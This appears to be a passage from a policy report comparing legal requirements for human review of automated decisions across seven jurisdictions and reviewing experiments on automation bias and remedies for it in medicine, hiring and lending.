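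The company could spend less by having a recruiter open each rejection, look at it for five seconds and click "confirm". The whole pile would take 47.5 minutes. The company could then describe its AI as decision support and tell applicants that a person made every decision. The law would still treat the decisions as automated, because the recruiter's involvement would not be meaningful. But the practice might go unchallenged for years, because applicants who believe that a person rejected them have little reason to ask about automated decisions.

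She would also be worse off than if the company had openly automated the decision. She would get the same rejection, but because a person was added to the process, she would lose the explanation and the right to a second look.

The ICO notes that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. It adds that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" because the legal category of automated decision-making requires the absence of meaningful human involvement. The low figures could mean that people do make the decisions in most companies. In a survey of businesses using AI that the ICO cites, 84% reported checking automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. But these are the companies' own descriptions, and Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that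 the regulator found much of employers' claimed human review was inconsistent or superficial.

California's regulator narrowed its definition of the technology covered, so the rules apply to fewer companies. An earlier draft included technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, so a company could have added a reviewer and still been covered. Under the final version, adding a reviewer who passes the test takes the company outside the rules. A company that wants to avoid notices and opt-outs now has a reason to make sure its paperwork describes such a reviewer.

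The incentive is not always harmful, since some companies will respond by having people review cases properly. A strict test makes that more likely, but only if someone checks the reviews. A regulator could ask for reviewers' notes, the time they spent on each file and a sample of their decisions, rather than accept a job description that mentions authority to override.

Another solution is to attach duties to a system's use or effect, whether or not a person signs off. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, and Colorado does it for technology that materially influences a decision. These laws make a nominal reviewer much less useful to a company. The drawback is that a company whose staff already examine every case carefully takes on many of the same duties as one that automates everything.

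### Seven jurisdictions compared

| Jurisdiction | Binding or voluntary | What triggers human involvement | Before or after the decision | What the reviewer must have | Is automation bias named? | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Voluntary | AI decisions in general (consider it); evaluations of people (should have it) | "An appropriate time" | Reasonable judgement that allows for automation bias; suitable training | Yes | No penalty under the guidelines |
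| Australia | Voluntary | High-stakes decisions, as a suggestion | Not fixed | Competence, authority, resources, training | No, but over-reliance is mentioned | No penalty under the guidance |
| Singapore | Voluntary | Probability and severity of harm; for agents, checkpoints such as irreversible actions | Before, if in the loop or at a checkpoint; during, if over the loop | Clear information; training in common failures | Yes, for agents | No penalty under the frameworks |
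| EU | Binding; AI Act oversight duties from December 2027 | GDPR: solely automated decisions with significant effects. AI Act: high-risk systems | GDPR: after, on request. AI Act: while the system is in use | GDPR: authority and competence to change the decision. AI Act: competence, training, authority, support | In the AI Act, not in Article 22 | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover (GDPR), usually €15 million or 3% (AI Act) |
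| UK | Binding Act; guidance still in draft | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | After, on request; real involvement before takes the decision outside the rules | In the draft: influence, authority, training, relevant data | Not in section 80 or the draft's main chapters on reviewers | Enforcement action; fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| South Korea | Binding | High-impact AI; fully automated decisions with significant effects | Oversight in use; reprocessing after, on request | Not specified in the two articles | Not in the two articles | Corrective orders and fines; up to 30 million won for defying an AI Basic Act order |
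| California | Binding; compliance by January 2027 | Significant decisions in which technology replaces or substantially replaces a person | After, if the business offers an appeal; real involvement before takes the decision outside the rules | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of relevant information, authority | No | Fines of about $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |

The voluntary texts from Australia and Singapore recommend human involvement where the possible harm is serious. The GDPR's Article 22 and the British and Californian data protection rules instead give people rights when decisions are made without human involvement. A company following Singapore's framework has no legal duty that it could avoid by appointing a reviewer, so it has less reason to pretend that a person is involved. It also faces no penalty for having no reviewer.

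A right to have a decision reviewed afterwards protects only the people who use it, so the explanation in the rejection letter matters almost as much as the reviewer. Oversight of the whole system can help people who never complain, but it may miss an error that affects only one person. Among the jurisdictions in the table, only the EU has laws that give every applicant refused by a high-risk system some protection of both kinds, and its oversight duties have not yet taken effect.

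Penalties also vary in size more than the table shows. If California's regulator treated each of the 570 rejected applicants as a separate violation, the fines could reach about $1.5 million, many times South Korea's maximum for defying an order. The UK and EU maximums are higher still for a large company, but regulators rarely impose them.

Two of the three voluntary regimes and the EU's AI Act mention automation bias, but the British, South Korean and Californian provisions on human involvement do not. Those provisions focus on what reviewers know and whether they may change the result. A regulator could still treat reviewers' habitual agreement with the AI as a lack of meaningful involvement, as the ICO suggested in 2019, but it would first need evidence of how the reviewers behave.

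## Experiments on how strongly people follow wrong AI advice

Experimenters can measure how often people follow wrong AI advice because they know which advice is wrong. A regulator who inspects a bank can see how often its loan officers agree with the model, but not how often they should have disagreed. The experimental results vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only a fifth of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another, hiring and banking professionals took little notice of the AI. Some of this variation comes from how the researchers measured automation bias.

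### What to compare

Like the override rate, the agreement rate can be the same for two loan officers who accept very different numbers of the model's errors. An accepted error is not always a sign of automation bias, because the officer might have made the same error without the model.

To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers can compare the decisions people make alone, with correct advice and with deliberately wrong advice. For example, officers might judge 80% of a set of difficult applications correctly when working alone, 95% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points. Without the results for officers working alone, an experimenter would see only the 35-point gap between 95% and 60%, and could not tell that 15 of those points were the benefit of correct advice.

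Researchers can also have the same people judge the same cases twice, with and without the AI, and count how often wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. They need to count changes from wrong to right too, or they will miss the errors that good advice prevented. The weakness of this method is that people sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, especially on hard cases. A control group that judged everything twice without AI would show how often that happens.

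Some researchers use a simpler rule. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This rule also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

### Spotting errors and being suspicious

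A reviewer can catch more of the AI's errors by getting better at recognising them, or just by overruling the AI more often. Researchers can measure these two effects separately using signal detection theory, which was first developed for tasks like watching a radar screen.

Suppose the loan officer feels some degree of suspicion about each recommendation and overrules the model when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations usually seem more suspicious than right ones, but some right ones seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. Sensitivity is the difference in average suspicion between wrong and right recommendations, so it measures how well the officer can tell them apart. The threshold measures how ready the officer is to accept the model's recommendations in general.

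An experimenter can work out both from the two shares in the earlier loan calculation: d, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and f, the share of right outputs the reviewer spoils. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output, then:

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

threshold = −½ × [z(d) + z(f)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A sensitivity of 0 means the officer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a high threshold means the officer rarely overrules anything.

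The table compares the officer in the earlier calculation with two others, each reviewing 1,000 decisions of which the model got 100 wrong:

| Officer | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Sensitivity | Threshold | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original officer | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 | 105 |
| More suspicious, but no better at spotting errors | 60% | 12.8% | 1.39 | 0.44 | 155 |
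| Better at spotting errors, with the same threshold | 50% | 2.9% | 1.90 | 0.95 | 76 |

The suspicious officer corrects 20 more errors than the original officer but wrongly overturns about 70 more good decisions. In an experiment that measured only responses to wrong advice, this officer would look like the best of the three.

Automation bias can affect either number. If an officer sees the same warning signs as before but gives the model the benefit of the doubt, their threshold has risen. If they stop reading the files properly because a recommendation is already there, their sensitivity has fallen. A bank would want to know which has changed, because telling an officer who isn't reading the files properly to be more sceptical would not make them better at finding mistakes.

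### Flight simulators and mammograms

Much of the early research concerned aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared two groups on a simulated flight, one of which had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. The researchers told them that the ordinary instruments were completely reliable and the computer very reliable but not infallible, so the students with the computer could have caught its mistakes by checking the instruments. The group without the computer performed better.

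*Automation*, a related report Skitka wrote for NASA, compares performance on identical events with and without an aid. It concludes that the aid itself caused the errors of omission, and that people are not simply complacent in general. But on events where the aid did not fail, people who had it did modestly better. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends partly on how often it fails, which researchers set in an experiment.

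*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the best-known medical experiment, found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

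*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. The last column of this table applies them to the 40 mammograms, on which the supposed AI made 12 errors:

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Approximate errors in 40 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15 |
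| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11 or 12 |

The fall in accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. All 50 readings came with a suggestion, so the experiment has no unaided readings for comparison. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the 12 difficult mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points rather than 60.

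The radiologists did not accept every suggestion. The inexperienced ones rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions and gave the right rating on about 20% of the mammograms with wrong ones. They may have rejected more of the wrong suggestions but chosen another wrong rating, since the scale has several categories. Even so, they seem to have had great difficulty telling good suggestions from bad. After review, the two less experienced groups made more errors than the 12 in the suggestions, and the very experienced group made only slightly fewer.

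*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) was a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false alarms. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group was tiny, so the last result is weak evidence that false alarms don't affect experts, particularly as the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did badly when the suggestions were wrong.

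### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, used a real AI system and 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals: 9 sports medicine experts, 16 trainees in the field and 15 other orthopaedic clinicians. The clinicians used MRI scans and patient records to decide whether a knee ligament, the anterior cruciate ligament, had ruptured. Each clinician read 200 scans and read them again 14 days later, once with the AI and once without it, in random order.

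The AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In the 8,000 readings with AI, clinicians given correct advice got 833 answers right that they had got wrong alone, and those given wrong advice got 132 wrong that they had got right alone. The published breakdown implies that the AI alone was about 91% accurate on these scans, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone.

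The breakdown also shows why the agreement rate is a poor measure of automation bias. Clinicians and AI were both right or both wrong in about 93% of readings, but automation bias, as the researchers defined it, accounted for only 1.7%. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still reached the correct diagnosis about two-thirds of the time, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses. Their review cut the AI's errors by more than half, so it was well worth having by the test in the earlier loan calculation.

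More worryingly, the paper reports that the 132 spoiled answers made up 45.5% of the clinicians' mistakes when they had the AI. That share is large partly because the clinicians made only 290 mistakes with the AI, compared with roughly 1,000 when they worked alone. If an AI removes most other errors, the errors it causes will be a bigger share of those that remain, even if they are rare.

A fairer measure of the bias counts only the scans that the AI got wrong and the clinician had read correctly alone. Clinicians ended up with a wrong answer on about 24% of these. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. In about 60 readings, clinicians who had been wrong alone became right even though the AI was wrong, so they evidently changed their minds about difficult scans between rounds. The experiment had no group that read the scans twice without AI to show how often this happens,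 so the effect of the wrong advice could be lower than 24%.

The AI misled less experienced clinicians more often than experts, but it also corrected them more often. On average, it misled each expert on 1.6 scans and corrected them on 4.4. For each clinician from outside sports medicine, the figures were 4.5 and 36.1. A hospital that kept the AI from its least experienced staff to avoid automation bias would have lost most of the benefit.

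Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and told them not to rely completely on the system, especially when its displayed confidence was low. Yet wrong advice misled them most often in a range where the AI's confidence was only 25%, and in that range they did worse with the AI than without it. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. A company should therefore give little weight to its reviewers' own accounts of whether they defer too much.

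Some of the researchers worked for the company that developed the AI, so the finding that it helped overall calls for more caution than the finding that it also misled people.

### Faulty advice from a language model

An AI that reads knee scans gives a diagnosis and a number, whereas a language model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

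Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o without added errors, and the other half could consult ones in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and everyone could also use ordinary medical resources. Three other physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

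The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors reduced first-choice accuracy by about 29 points on the other three.

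The trial shows that changing the advice changed the physicians' answers, even though they could ignore it and had the training that many guidelines recommend. It had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so some physicians may have done badly on the cases with planted errors because those cases were hard and they lacked the help that the other group received. The paper attributes the whole difference between the groups to automation bias, but the trial's design does not support that conclusion.

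Experiments with an unaided group suggest that at least part of such a difference arises because wrong advice makes people do worse than they would alone. In one experiment in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants with faulty AI support made more errors on a classification task, even after a warning, than those who worked without help.

### Choosing job applicants

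Unlike most medical cases, a choice among good job applicants may have more than one right answer. Bias then shows only in the pattern of many choices, as with the company that ranked 600 applicants. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct an AI that favoured applicants of one race.

The researchers recruited people online in the United States and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 of them. In each, the participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that the work histories of these four were about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without AI, then made three more choices with AI recommendations, one set neutral, one moderately biased and one severely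 biased, in random order.

Participants showed no significant preference by race when they had no AI advice or when the AI's recommendations were neutral. When the AI recommended only white candidates for a well-paid job, about 90% of choices favoured them, and when it recommended only non-white candidates, about 91% did. For low-paid jobs the figures were around 85%. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. In one version for well-paid jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time.

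Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor could still be influenced by them. For well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only the non-white candidates than when they had no AI.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so using the AI to break a tie was not a mistake in any single choice. The results therefore don't mean that people follow 90% of wrong advice. The unfairness appeared only when the researchers added up the choices.

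A larger experiment with professionals, run by the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, had a very different result. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying borrowed money.

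About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs about equally, but only weakly. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and an early summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, said the overseers had "largely ignored AI advice".

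The advice still had an effect. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. A small influence on each choice was enough to change which group lost out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore emphasises instead that people followed the AI equally whether or not it was fair. Both summaries fit the data. A bank whose officers often override the model could still pass on its discrimination.

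In the researchers' tests, the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, so a professional who followed it could earn more while treating women worse. Its advice was therefore wrong in a different sense from a false diagnosis. In follow-up interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness.

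Several differences could explain the gap between the two hiring experiments. The American participants were mostly not recruitment specialists, and their candidates were nearly tied. The European professionals saw a grade for each characteristic, had just stated their own preferences and, in one group, were warned about discrimination. Because these factors all differed at once, the experiments cannot show which made people more independent.

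### People who trusted an algorithm no more than an expert

The political scientists Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, as the term "automation bias" suggests. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some participants got the prediction from an algorithm and others from a human expert. They found no automation bias in their first two experiments, nor in a third with 1,345 civil servants.

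The finding is narrower than it sounds because the experiment defines automation bias as following the algorithm more readily than the expert. People who followed bad predictions from both equally often would show no automation bias. Whether the loan officer would also have deferred to a mistaken colleague makes no difference to the woman refused a loan, but it matters to a bank choosing a remedy. If its officers defer to any confident recommendation, a campaign about the dangers of AI would not address the cause.

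In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A reviewer with this tendency may catch errors that harm some applicants but miss the same errors when they harm others, and this difference would not show up in an average catch rate.

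The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment offers only limited support for selective acceptance, because the professionals' own preferences affected whom they chose about as much without AI as with it.

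### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. People and AI together tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

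For a bank whose officers now decide without AI, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and the average result is encouraging. But if a bank's model already outperforms its officers, the relevant comparison is with the model alone, and adding an officer to check each decision may make the results worse, as in the earlier loan calculation.

The average does not predict the result in any particular case. The knee AI was more accurate than the average clinician, yet clinicians using it were more accurate than either. They had the patient's records as well as the scan, and they were good at recognising the AI's mistakes. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were not good at recognising mistakes, and they made more errors than there were in the suggestions they reviewed.

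### Error rates, stakes and time

Researchers have to show people enough wrong advice to measure how they respond. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to meet 12 errors. Most experimenters therefore make errors much more common, and keep the sessions short:

| Experiment | Wrong or biased advice | Exposure to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Mammography* | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | 50 mammograms |
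| Wang and colleagues | About 9%, from a real system | 200 scans |
| Physician trial in Pakistan | 3 of 6 cases, for half the physicians | 75 minutes |
| Wilson and colleagues | 2 of the 3 sets of recommendations each person saw | Up to 12 minutes |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Biased throughout, for about a third of the professionals | 12 pairs of applicants |

A high error rate gives participants a reason for suspicion that they would not have at work. Lyell and Coiera's review found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems, which suggests that real reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did. But planted errors may be more or less convincing than a real system's. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the researchers invented both the AI and its error rate.

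The stakes were also low. The European professionals earned about €4 to €6 on average from their choices, and no applicant lost a job. A doctor with a real patient might check more carefully, or might follow the AI because going against it would be harder to defend if something went wrong. The clinicians reading knee scans could not examine the knee, as they could in a clinic if they were unsure.

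Short sessions cannot show what happens after months of use. Nicolas Spatola reports that systems that give direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and that people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola adds in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that time pressure and productivity targets encourage this reliance. The physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case, whereas a loan officer with 200 files to approve in four hours has 72 seconds for each and may have been using the same model for two years.

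## Experiments on ways to reduce automation bias

A footnote in Japan's guidelines reports two remedies for automation bias: training people in the limits of AI, and having them work out their own reasons before they approve its judgement. Researchers have tested versions of both, along with explanations, confidence scores and other measures that guidance elsewhere recommends. Some of these measures help people reject wrong outputs, but none does so reliably, and some also lead people to reject correct ones.

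*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reducing one can increase the other, as with the more suspicious officer in the earlier comparison, so a bank needs to know both rates.

### Warnings and training

A warning is the cheapest form of training. Vicente and Matute tested several warnings in three experiments. Participants classified invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples, but it was always wrong about one type, which made up ten of them.

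The first experiment had 175 students. Those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with 29% for students who read nothing about its accuracy. Students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information, misclassified 20%. Only the gap between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the later AI-assisted trials. The warning did not make students worse at classifying the samples the AI got right.

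A more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors in the second experiment. But when Vicente and Matute repeated that experiment with 243 people, the warning made little difference while the AI was on. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 35% for unwarned participants. People without the AI misclassified 4%. The warning made more difference after the researchers switched the AI off, when the rates fell to 15% for warned participants and 24% for unwarned ones.

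In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants in both AI groups said afterwards that they had noticed the AI making errors. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%, but knowing how often an AI is wrong is not enough to identify which recommendations to reject.

There is less evidence about longer training. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group for comparison. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, 3.9% of West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice, compared with 9.0% of the general public, yet the cadets were no more willing to follow correct advice. Their military training might explain why fewer cadets followed wrong advice, but cadets also differ from the public in many other ways.

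Unlike a warning, practice can show people what an AI's errors look like. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, but does not test them. The clinicians who read knee scans saw some of the AI's errors beforehand, but that experiment had no comparison group that did not see them.

Ordinary practice could make automation bias worse. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research in which people learned after each decision whether they had been right, and came to rely on the AI more after repeatedly seeing it give correct advice. A new loan officer who practised on 100 typical files would see the model get about 90 right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experience with a system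 strongly shapes how they use it later. A bank would therefore probably do better to include many of the model's real mistakes in the first training session.

### Answering before seeing the AI's output

One way to apply Japan's second remedy is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. Measures like this, which interrupt quick judgements, are called "cognitive forcing". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

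The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed 199 people recruited online photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right about that ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient:

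| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions.

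Participants found the forcing designs more complex, though no more mentally demanding. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a bank should not choose its software based on which screen its officers prefer. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the main results do not show how well answering first works on its own.

Kokje and colleagues tested a form of it separately in 2026. In their final experiment, 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time either gave its answer alongside the photographs, or appeared only after a participant had answered and only if it disagreed. Participants could then change their minds. The published breakdown allows a comparison of both error rates:

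| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers that participants did not end up sharing | 72% | 62% |
| Right AI answers that participants rejected | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final errors per 1,000 decisions | 77 | 68 |

The AI alone would have made 75 errors per 1,000. Having participants answer before seeing the AI's output produced the fewest errors, although its advantage over showing the output immediately was not statistically significant. This approach seems to have helped because participants discarded fewer right answers, the opposite of what its supporters usually promise.

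Participants caught fewer of the AI's errors because they sometimes made the same mistake. The AI's answer then matched theirs, so the software gave them no reason to look again. At a bank that used this design, nobody would reopen a file containing a forged payslip if the officer and the model had both approved the loan. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, participants kept a correct first answer about 84% of the time.

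People who have answered first may also defend a wrong answer. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that when dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases. The advice therefore corrected 139 answers and made 82 right answers wrong, whereas always following it would have corrected 1,384 and made 569 wrong. Trying to reduce automation bias would have been the wrong remedy for these dermatologists, because they rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

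Answering first does not suit every task either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of cognitive forcing all failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly on people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. For loan officers, the evidence justifies a trial of answering first, but not yet requiring every officer to do it on every file.

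### Explanations

An explanation gives a reviewer something to check but can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, the AI's written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect.

In other experiments, explanations did not help. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an automated aid that recommended left or right manoeuvres. People followed its wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time when the system was more transparent and 51.3% when it was less transparent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, they followed correct recommendations 75.3% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Physicians in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* did no better against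 misleading answers after seeing the model's reasoning.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests that results are mixed because people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit. In its five studies (731 participants in total), explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch, according to *AI Watchdog*.

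For the woman refused a loan, a useful explanation might name the hospital bill and link to the line in her bank statement, so that the officer could check it within seconds. Checking three fluent paragraphs about her "spending profile" would take the officer longer than believing them. New Zealand's suggestion that software should display intermediate results also has some support. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people checked and steered data analysis better when the AI split it into steps they could edit.

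### Displayed confidence

A confidence score could help reviewers decide which outputs to examine closely. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people first used an AI without support, then with one of several kinds of support. Those who saw the AI's confidence levels became better at following it when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. Reflective questions encouraged more critical thinking, but people still tended to follow wrong suggestions.

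The most relevant trial with professionals is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings used for the traffic lights.

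The physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the gain could be small or substantial. The score combines cases with good and bad advice, so it does not show whether the signals made anyone reject a correct recommendation. It also does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The signals depend on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors, so if all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a physician might see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

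Some numbers shown with an AI's decision are of little help. Kokje and colleagues showed participants a percentage for how similar the AI judged two faces to be, either on every pair or only on request. Neither version led to better overall accuracy than the other, and people who asked for the percentage did worse when the AI was right. A loan model's score may be no more useful, because a predicted default risk of 48% does not measure how likely the recommendation is to be wrong.

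An AI can also withhold its output when its confidence is low, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped clinicians on balance but led them to miss more of the conditions they were looking for. They may have taken the lack of output to mean that nothing was wrong. A bank that hid uncertain recommendations would need to tell its officers why no recommendation appeared.

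### Accountability, effort and caseloads

Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy should give them a reason to check the AI's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 experiments for automation bias, and the results are consistent with this. Nine experiments found the bias, and five of those used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that found none all used experts on tasks that suited their work.

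The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI properly. Their lack of expertise could also explain the difference, so the pattern is only indirect evidence that accountability helps. It also matters what reviewers are accountable for. Vicente and Matute point out that people may follow AI advice against their own judgement because they expect to be blamed if they contradict it and are wrong. This is another reason for a bank to examine the recommendations its officers accept as well as those they override.

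Small amounts of effort also affect behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If an officer can accept a refusal with one click but must write 200 words to overrule it, the bank is giving the officer an incentive to agree, because agreeing saves time. The bank could ask for a short reason either way.

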